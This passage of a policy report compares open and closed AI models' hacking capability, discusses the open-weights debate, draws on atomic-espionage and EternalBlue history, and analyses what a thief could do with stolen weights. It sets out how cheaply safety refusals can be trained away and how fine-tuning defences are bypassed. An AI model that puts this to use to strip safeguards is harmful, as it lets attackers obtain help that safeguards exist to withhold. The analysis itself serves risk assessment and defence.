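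On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The lag was longer on AISI's 32-step simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for hacking even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

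The research group Lyptus estimated a similar lag of 5.7 months between the best closed and open models, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both estimates are right, the best open models can complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

The general lag has persisted, although some people expected it to disappear. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index in *Prediction* and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He doubted this because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The table adds two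 newer estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
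| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

These estimates use different tests and rules, so the two hacking figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October. The choice of test can greatly affect the estimated gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

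### What the figures miss

Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, which raises its score more than its ability to do new work. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open models do more of this training. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November so that developers can't train on most of it.

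A good score also doesn't guarantee that people find a model useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the attention it got in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns money from.

The measured lag also leaves out the time that companies hold models back. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, limits it to a few partners until its public release in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag would be four months, even though the open model came seven months after the developer finished its own. Epoch AI's index leaves out models with too few public test results, so it doesn't count models that never leave the company.

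The gap can be much larger on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's computer. The strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

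On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. An open developer's model was therefore about three months behind in being able to finish at all, but Kimi K3 had not caught up with the best closed models in how reliably it could finish.

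Progress in hacking has also been uneven. Epoch AI describes Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps above the earlier trend, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. But open models lead on some tasks. PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

Other errors favor the closed models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't optimize its setup for them. In the joint test, the institutes also switched off the American models' filters, which ordinary users can't do. Someone without approved access may therefore get more help with hacking from an open model than from a stronger closed one that refuses. The open model may also be far cheaper. AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so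 an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro usually gets less far.

### Why others catch up

Published research saves rivals from rediscovering everything. OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked when it introduced its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so later developers could start from a working method.

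Rivals have also used more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about three times as much to train V4-Pro, released in April 2026, as to train V3, released in December 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a July post for the company that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips, because it can't make enough of its own. He wants stricter export controls, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

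Better methods have reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, so Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score with about one-eleventh of the computing.

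General progress in methods probably explains only a small part of that saving. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from older models that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, 5.7 months of progress would reduce it by a factor of 2^(5.7/8), or about 1.6, leaving a factor of about seven unexplained. Distillation, Moonshot's own ideas or training towards the tests may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI also labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real saving could be much smaller.

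These numbers alone don't show how much each cause contributed to that factor of seven. The causes also reinforce one another, since a company that saves computing power through a published method or copied answers can use that computing power for a larger training run. Training the same model several times, leaving out a different advantage each time, would give a better comparison, but it would be extremely expensive at frontier scale.

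The effect of deliberate release is easier to isolate, because a company can build a strong model and keep it closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model with a score of 150.0. Meta, an early leader in open models with Llama, kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026. In October, however, NVIDIA and the American start-up Reflection released open models for businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. If Moonshot and Z.ai closed their next models, the measured lag would grow even if both companies kept improving their models at the same rate.

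### The dispute over release

Kimi K3's strong performance and low price alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distillation (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On 24 July, a group of companies led by NVIDIA and Microsoft published a letter defending open weights, according to Fortune (2026).

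PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can examine open models and fix their weaknesses, and that a few closed models create single points of failure that someone could breach.

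Many signatories stand to gain from open weights. The State of AI points out that NVIDIA sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Fireworks AI makes money by hosting them. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from restrictions on cheaper competitors. But the two sides overlap. Of the eleven outside partners Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing, eight signed the letter, including Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. A company can want early access to the strongest model and oppose a ban on weaker ones without contradiction.

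Hugging Face's response to its July breach is the best practical example for the signatories. When commercial models' safeguards blocked staff from submitting the attack code, they switched to running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

The example shows that a defender can need a model that no remote provider can block. It doesn't show that the model must be at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was months behind and still worked. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers could also solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, provided that the version those teams use accepts attack code.

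The most serious objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. The signatories concede that weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. If researchers discover a dangerous use for a closed model six months after launch, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one already have it. Open-source software is a poor comparison because users of faulty software usually want the fix.

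If every developer compares its model only with the previous open one, a series of small steps can lead to a capability that nobody would have agreed to publish at once. This can happen even if each developer is right that its own release adds little risk because a similar open model already exists.

Amodei also objects that attackers may benefit more than defenders. He worries particularly about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. The evidence for software is more concrete. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model doesn't have to find a flaw first, because the published fix points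 to it. Mozilla could respond by delivering its fixes sooner.

Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos irrelevant. Kimi K3's results a month later suggest that this claim was premature for the hardest attacks, but GLM-5.3's work on Firefox shows that a model can do damage without matching frontier models.

Amodei doesn't support a ban on open weights. He says stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals and hostile governments. He wants mandatory tests for dangerous abilities before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei has the better argument for the most dangerous capabilities, because a rule that waits for demonstrated harm can't stop the release that caused it. But testing would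 have to be global to work, which he acknowledges is a large practical weakness. An American law alone could not have stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing their weights.

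## Two earlier exclusive capabilities that were lost

Governments have lost exclusive capabilities too. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years after its first test in July 1945. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, secretly used a hacking tool called EternalBlue for more than five years, until an outside group published it. Theft played a part in both losses, but the Soviet Union needed years to turn stolen secrets into a bomb, while attackers used EternalBlue within weeks of its publication.

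### What the atomic spies passed on

A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of fissile material, such as plutonium or uranium-235. The simplest bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. A more advanced design, implosion, uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so squeezing the core to twice its normal density cuts the amount needed to a quarter.

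Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He later confessed that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In September 1945 he reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. A month later Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb.

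Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, when he was 19. His material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but a US Energy Department history from OSTI calls it an important supplement and confirmation. A second source was valuable because the Soviets feared that the documents might be American disinformation.

Security staff at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read mail but didn't catch a single spy, as the historian Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). The Americans identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. An official who concluded in 1948 that the design was safe because nobody had caught a spy at Los Alamos would have been wrong. Similarly, the absence of known thefts of frontier weights doesn't prove that none have occurred.

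### How much time the spying saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American implosion bomb. Most estimates of the time saved by espionage are fairly small. The Atomic Heritage Foundation cites experts who credit Fuchs with one to two years, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two to three years.

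Some of those who made such estimates wanted credit for the bomb. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said the intelligence saved "one or two years at most" in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the Soviet bomb possible. Angry scientists responded by publishing secret records of their own work. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them off false trails, but said it had left them many questions to answer.

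Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify because the Soviets also redid the work independently. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks they may not have saved any time, because they checked what the spies sent so laboriously. He accepts that the intelligence greatly reduced their uncertainty. That could be valuable, since a country that knows a design works can commit its scarce plutonium to it with more confidence.

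Three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, according to the National Security Archive. They were wrong by almost four years, and Holloway's estimate of the effect of spying would explain only part of the error. A history published by the CIA attributes the mistake partly to using America's own experience as a timetable. The analysts didn't allow for espionage, information the Americans had published themselves, help from German scientists, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

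An AI company could make a similar mistake if it estimated its lead from how long its own research had taken.

### Why uranium and industry still set the pace

The Soviet Union began its bomb project with very little uranium. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), its scientists had only 1.5 tons at the end of 1940, and most of the known deposits were scattered and poor. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. Beria's secret police took over the mines and forced prisoners to work in them, but by spring 1945 the Soviets had only 430 tons of ore, much less than the Americans had.

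The uranium shortage stalled the project after the war, until the Soviet Union obtained large amounts from Czechoslovakia and its occupation zone in Germany. It then had to turn some of that uranium into plutonium. Its first production reactor began working satisfactorily only in autumn 1948, less than a year before the test.

A simple model shows why a stolen design might save so little time. If *D* is the date on which scientists have a working design and *M* is the date on which they have enough fissile material, the earliest possible test date is

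*T* = max(*D*, *M*).

Suppose the Soviets would have finished their own design in 1948 (an invented date) and had enough plutonium only in 1949. Receiving the design in 1945 would then not have brought the test forward, because they would still have had to wait for the plutonium. Espionage probably did save some time, though, because spies also sent information about reactors and uranium separation, which could have helped the Soviets produce fissile material sooner.

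The implosion design the spies supplied also weakened the attempt by Britain and the United States to control uranium by buying up the world's best ore. The poorer Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, which works in an implosion bomb but not in the simpler one. Separating enough uranium-235 from that ore for the simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

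Advanced chips limit AI developers in somewhat the same way that fissile material limited the Soviets. Someone who steals a training method still needs chips, but a better method reduces how many they need, as implosion reduced the fissile material needed for a bomb. American export controls on chips therefore resemble the attempt to buy up uranium, and may be vulnerable to the same combination of stolen knowledge and unexpected supplies.

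But chips are much harder to control than plutonium. Companies make them in large numbers for ordinary customers, and anyone with money can rent them over the internet from another country. A company can also use the same chips to train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its core. Controls on chips may slow a competitor, but they can't make chips as scarce as uranium was for the Soviet Union in 1945.

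The comparison fails more seriously for weight theft. Fuchs could explain how to build a bomb, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium, whereas a model's weights are already the finished product. The closest atomic equivalent would be stealing finished bomb cores, although weights, unlike cores, can be copied.

### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Server Message Block, the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. By sending specially prepared data to a vulnerable computer, an attacker could run any program on it without the owner clicking on anything. Once inside a network, the attacker could use the same method to move quickly from one machine to the next.

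| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| For more than five years before the leak | The NSA uses EternalBlue without telling Microsoft about the flaw |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes a first set of NSA hacking tools |
| March 2017 | Microsoft, which the NSA has by now warned, releases a patch |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
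| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

The NSA knew how dangerous EternalBlue was. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, quotes former employees who called the intelligence from the tool "unreal" and compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". In the early years, EternalBlue often crashed the computers it attacked, and a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw it exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

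Nobody has established publicly how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in 2016, had allegedly copied almost the agency's whole library of hacking tools, and former officials said the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to ones he took. That doesn't prove Martin was the source, but it means an insider had probably taken the tools out of the agency's control at least once.

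An attacker can also reveal a tool by using it. The hacking group Buckeye likely found and repurposed EternalBlue, according to Wikipedia. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye had used a version of related NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. It suggested that the group might have reconstructed them from traffic recorded during an attack. If so, the NSA lost exclusive use of some of its tools without anyone stealing its files.

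### "Nobody but us"

The NSA had to weigh the intelligence it could collect through the flaw against the risk to all Windows users, including the American military. Its approach to such choices is called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* describes the idea as protecting communications against all spying except by methods so difficult or inaccessible that only the United States can use them. If the NSA thinks no rival can exploit a flaw, it can leave the flaw open with less fear that someone will use it against Americans.

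Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that would take "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. A rival that learned of the weakness would still need the computers. Buchanan describes a possible case in which many systems share the same large prime numbers when they agree on encryption keys. A machine that could break one such prime a year would cost an estimated several hundred million dollars, and breaking one could expose two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks. It is not publicly known whether the NSA built this machine.

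EternalBlue didn't have that kind of protection because it ran on ordinary computers. The NSA's advantage depended on nobody else discovering the flaw independently or stealing the tool. By Hayden's standard, EternalBlue seems a weak case for "nobody but us".

A secret back door has the same problem. Buchanan thinks the NSA probably had one placed in the network equipment of the American company Juniper in 2008, though Juniper denies acting at the agency's direction. In 2012 someone else, quite possibly a foreign intelligence service, changed a few numbers in the code so that the back door worked for them. This took very little work because the back door was already there.

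Officials disagreed with critics about how often the NSA should keep such secrets. Keith Alexander, who ran the agency until 2014, said it reported about 90% of the flaws it found. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, thought disclosing all of them would be "unilateral disarmament". Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, notes that American policy since January 2014 had been to disclose new flaws unless an agency successfully argued for keeping one. But Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, says it was unclear whether every flaw went through that process and whether officials periodically reviewed the ones they had kept.

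The percentage is not very reassuring, because one flaw in Windows can matter more than hundreds in obscure programs. Still, outsiders can't fairly judge the decision to keep EternalBlue without knowing what the NSA learned from it. Project Glasswing instead used a temporary advantage in hacking to get flaws repaired.

### Why the patch didn't end the damage

WannaCry struck about two months after Microsoft released the patch. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment to unlock them. Its victims included British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil. NotPetya followed in June and hit Ukrainian ministries, banks and metro systems before spreading to other countries.

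A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Hospitals and factories often delay updates because they can't easily switch off their machines or an update might break old software. Some critics also thought the government should have stressed how serious this flaw was. The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities* argues that users would have had much longer to update if the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier.

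Even a high rate of patching may not stop a program that spreads by itself. Suppose an infected computer would infect *k* others if none had the patch, and a share *p* of computers have it. The attack shrinks only if

*k*(1 − *p*) < 1.

If *k* is 20 (an invented figure), more than 95% of computers need the patch. At 90%, each infected computer still infects two others on average, and the attack keeps growing.

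NotPetya could also spread from one unpatched computer to some patched ones on the same network, because it collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others. EternalBlue remained useful to criminals. Blake Darché, a former NSA analyst, told CyberScoop that he expected spies and criminals to use it for years.

### Which precedent a stolen model resembles

The Soviet Union tested its bomb nearly four years after Beria received the implosion plan, while WannaCry came about four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Turning a description of the Windows flaw into an attack would have taken time and skill, but the Shadow Brokers released the working tool, which the Washington Post said even a novice could use.

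Stolen algorithmic insights are more like the implosion plan, because the recipient still has to build something with them. Fuchs's information was useful because the Soviet Union had capable physicists and could build reactors.

Stolen weights are more like EternalBlue, because the developer has already done the difficult work and the holder doesn't need to understand it. They are most like it when the model is small enough to run on a laptop, as LLaMA did within days of its leak. A very large model falls between the two precedents, because few people own the hardware to run it. But a company or a state could get that hardware much faster than the Soviets got plutonium.

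A stolen model could remain dangerous for longer than EternalBlue, which depended on one flaw that Microsoft could fix. Even if software companies repair every flaw a stolen model has found, whoever holds the model can use it to look for more, and the developer can't remove that ability from the stolen copy. But more secure software would make flaws harder to find, and newer models would reduce the advantage of having the stolen one.

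How quickly the damage spreads also depends on what the thief does with the copy. Much of the harm from EternalBlue resulted from its publication, which gave it to ordinary criminals as well as to North Korea, which Western governments blamed for WannaCry, and Russia, which they blamed for NotPetya. A state that stole a frontier model might keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb design. The capability would then have one new holder instead of thousands, at least until someone stole it again. The NSA had strict rules about when its staff could use EternalBlue, but somebody still took a copy.

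## What someone can do with a stolen copy

A stolen model is a set of files, and running it takes suitable chips, software, and people who understand that software. The holder may also need to train the model further to remove its refusals. These costs affect who would find a model worth stealing and what they would do with it.

### The hardware for one copy

Mistral Large 4 is a good stand-in for a stolen frontier model because it is large and Mistral has published its size. Anyone can download the weights, which Mistral released on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

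The model divides its 1.05 trillion weights into groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few for each token. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) cites technical documentation that says only about 49 billion weights are active at a time, while Stanciuc gives 52 billion. All the others still have to be in memory, because the router may pick them for the next token. The total number of weights therefore determines how many chips a user needs, while the number of active weights determines how much computing each token takes, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips.

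At one byte per weight, Large 4 takes up 1,050 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 in total, so the model just fits. The remaining 78 gigabytes are for the software's working memory, including its record of every conversation in progress, and a few long coding tasks running at once might fill that space.

A compressed copy needs less hardware. According to Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, the version with about 4 bits per weight is 610 gigabytes, and Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips for it. People outside Mistral have compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, small enough for a top-end Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has published a measurement of how much that reduces the model's quality.

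Renting the chips is affordable. Epoch AI assumed about $2 an hour for an H100, an older chip with less memory than the H200. Even at twice that rate, eight chips would cost $32 an hour, and the $10,000 budget that RAND allows an OC2 attacker would cover 13 days. A closed frontier model could well be bigger than Large 4, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of theirs. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would fill 20 H200s at one byte per weight, before counting working memory.

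Training is on a different scale. Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so Large 4 needs about 2 × 49 billion, or 10¹¹, operations for each token. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. With that many operations, Large 4 could process

5 × 10²⁶ / 10¹¹ = 5 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

A service that processed a trillion tokens a day would take almost 14 years to finish them. This is only an illustration. It combines the training of one model with the running of another, and Epoch AI based its estimate largely on vague public statements by xAI.

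The calculation also understates the cost of running a model, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Prices give a more cautious comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens written by Large 4, that sum would buy about 230 trillion tokens. This is roughly a twentieth of the calculation's figure, but still far more than most thieves could use.

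### Software and staff

Free software can run very large models. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* gives a short command that starts Mistral's previous model, which has 675 billion weights, on one server with eight H200 GPUs.

A stolen closed model would take more work, because public software doesn't support a private architecture. The thief would have to write code that matches the weights, and would also need the tokenizer, the small file that translates between text and numbered tokens. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The work probably needs a few engineers who have run large models before. If the developer sells access to the same model, they could find mistakes by comparing their copy's answers with the real service's.

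An agent also needs a program that lets it issue commands and use tools, but a thief doesn't have to steal the developer's version. Anthropic says that public frameworks for hacking agents reproduce much of what it saw a suspected state-sponsored group use in 2025.

### Removing the safeguards

A stolen copy runs without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, which can make it more useful than a paid subscription. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists scores on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and fix software flaws. A preview of Large 4 scored 82%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, with a note that both declined some tasks. On another security test in the same table, Astra had the highest score of the seven models. Astra's 0% therefore probably reflects its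 safeguards, and someone with its weights might get help that OpenAI's ordinary customers can't.

If the refusals come from training, the holder has to remove them, but this is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one GPU and less than $200 to retrain Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which had 70 billion weights, to stop refusing harmful requests. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the requests in two standard tests. They kept the cost down by training a small set of added weights instead of changing all the originals. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tests for this kind of tampering, cites later work in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals. Even ordinary retraining on harmless material can weaken refusals by accident.

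The same job would cost more for a trillion-weight model, mainly because the whole model has to be in memory while the added weights train. It would still cost very little compared with the model's original training.

Some researchers have tried to harden models against retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using attacks that involve no retraining. On one set of harmful requests, the most effective single attack raised the share the model answered from 13% to 85% without a defence, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

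Those figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack worked. With one variation chosen in advance, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. TAR therefore gave real protection against an attacker who tries only one variation, but someone who has stolen a frontier model can try as many as he likes and would probably try many. The experiment also used another AI model to judge whether answers were harmful, which doesn't show whether they were correct or useful.

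A thief may not have to remove a model's restrictions, because developers sometimes make less restricted versions for trusted users. Mistral did this for selected security experts and public authorities before it released Large 4. If such a version is on the same servers as the standard one, the thief can take it instead.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove partly because the knowledge needed to carry out the refused requests is still in the model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out by removing texts related to biological weapons from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtering caused no measured loss of other abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. However, they could still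 use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on the result. It reports that rewriting an unfiltered model's weights, without changing its answers, made the model look about as resistant to tampering as a filtered one. The paper concludes that filtering itself may have little or no effect on that resistance.

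A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose a developer replaces a weight *w* with *u*/10, where *u* starts out ten times as large as *w* was. The model gives the same answers as before. But the error changes a tenth as fast with *u* as it did with *w*, so in the simplest form of training each step moves *u* a tenth as far as it would have moved *w*. Because *w* is now *u*/10, each step changes *w* by a hundredth as much as before, even though the model has lost no knowledge. An attacker who noticed could convert *u* back to *w*. The number of steps an attack takes is therefore poor evidence of what knowledge a model contains.

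Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A model can be useful to most people without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. Removing Mythos Preview's hacking skill would have protected the public from anyone who stole the model, but it would also have made the model useless to Project Glasswing's members.

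### Four possible holders

| Holder | Main gain | Hardware limit | Keep it secret or spread it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Hacking and research that the developer can't see or stop | Small for a few operations, serious for use across a whole country | Secret, though it might share with chosen companies or allies |
| Rival company | A better teacher for its own models, and a strong internal assistant | Usually small, since it already runs large models | Secret, to avoid lawsuits and sanctions |
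| Criminal group | Something to sell or hold to ransom, and unrestricted help with attacks | A server with enough memory, rented or hijacked | Sell access, or publish if the victim won't pay |
| The public | A free frontier model, for good and bad uses | Severe for individuals, less so for businesses | Already spread |

A state would gain a lot from being able to use a stolen copy without the developer seeing. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking hacking group, which it links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude to rewrite its malicious software whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic could detect and disrupt the operation because the requests passed through its servers. It would not have seen those requests if the group had run a stolen copy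 on its own machines. A state that can use a model unobserved has good reason to keep the theft secret, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic espionage.

A company has less to gain from running the stolen model openly, because users might recognise it, as they did with Miqu. It could instead train its own model on the copy's answers. Having the weights would give it the full probabilities and all of the hidden reasoning, and the original developer would have no accounts to ban.

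A stolen model's hidden reasoning may be less valuable for training another model than it sounds. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries that ordinary users get. The copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing OpenAI tested, and otherwise the copy trained on summaries did better. A company that stole a model could still save money and avoid detection, but its student model might not be much better than that of a company that had paid for answers.

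A rival's researchers would also learn from the weights how large the model is and how its parts fit together, but they would learn much less about how the developer trained it.

Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took more than a terabyte of customer data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. At one byte per weight, Large 4 is about that size. The case suggests that the affiliates would use stolen weights for extortion too, though it doesn't show that they could steal them from a frontier developer, which presumably has stronger defences. A developer that paid could never confirm that the criminals had deleted their copy.

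Criminals would find it less convenient to use the model themselves. Help Net Security reports that Symantec caught a hacking tool that searches the internet for AI models whose owners have left them open, then uses them to plan attacks. A criminal who can use someone else's running model doesn't need weights or chips. The tool's operators also seem to have put their cryptocurrency-mining software on servers for security cameras, which have far too little memory for a trillion-weight model. A gang with a stolen frontier model would probably rent chips under a false name or break into a data centre.

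If the weights became public, most people still couldn't run them at home, but businesses, universities and hostile governments could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that many users of open weights lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. This might limit misuse at first, but only until one capable person removed the safeguards and uploaded the result. The same review says that open models help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because nobody is monitoring the search. A stolen copy would help them even more, since it is the same model that the developer is still selling.

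Publication would also help safety researchers and defenders, but they might hesitate to use stolen property, whereas criminals wouldn't.

### Spread after the first theft

A stolen model may spread beyond the first thief. Copying it costs almost nothing, and a thief who sells it still has the model. Buyers can then resell it at a lower price, which gives criminals a reason to sell subscription access instead of the files. If a state shares its copy with a favoured company, weaknesses in either one's security could let someone else steal it.

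If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *q* of leaking the copy in a given year, the chance that it is still contained after *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

If each holder has a 10% chance each year of failing to contain the model (*q*, an invented figure), one holder has a 90% chance of keeping it contained for a year. The chance that five holders all keep it contained is 59% over one year and 35% over two. These figures treat the holders' risks as independent, but the real risks would be linked, since the holders might use the same vulnerable software.

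It is still worth limiting the damage after the first theft. A developer that finds out early might persuade a court to order hosting sites to remove the files, or help software makers fix the flaws the model is best at finding.

### Export controls on chips

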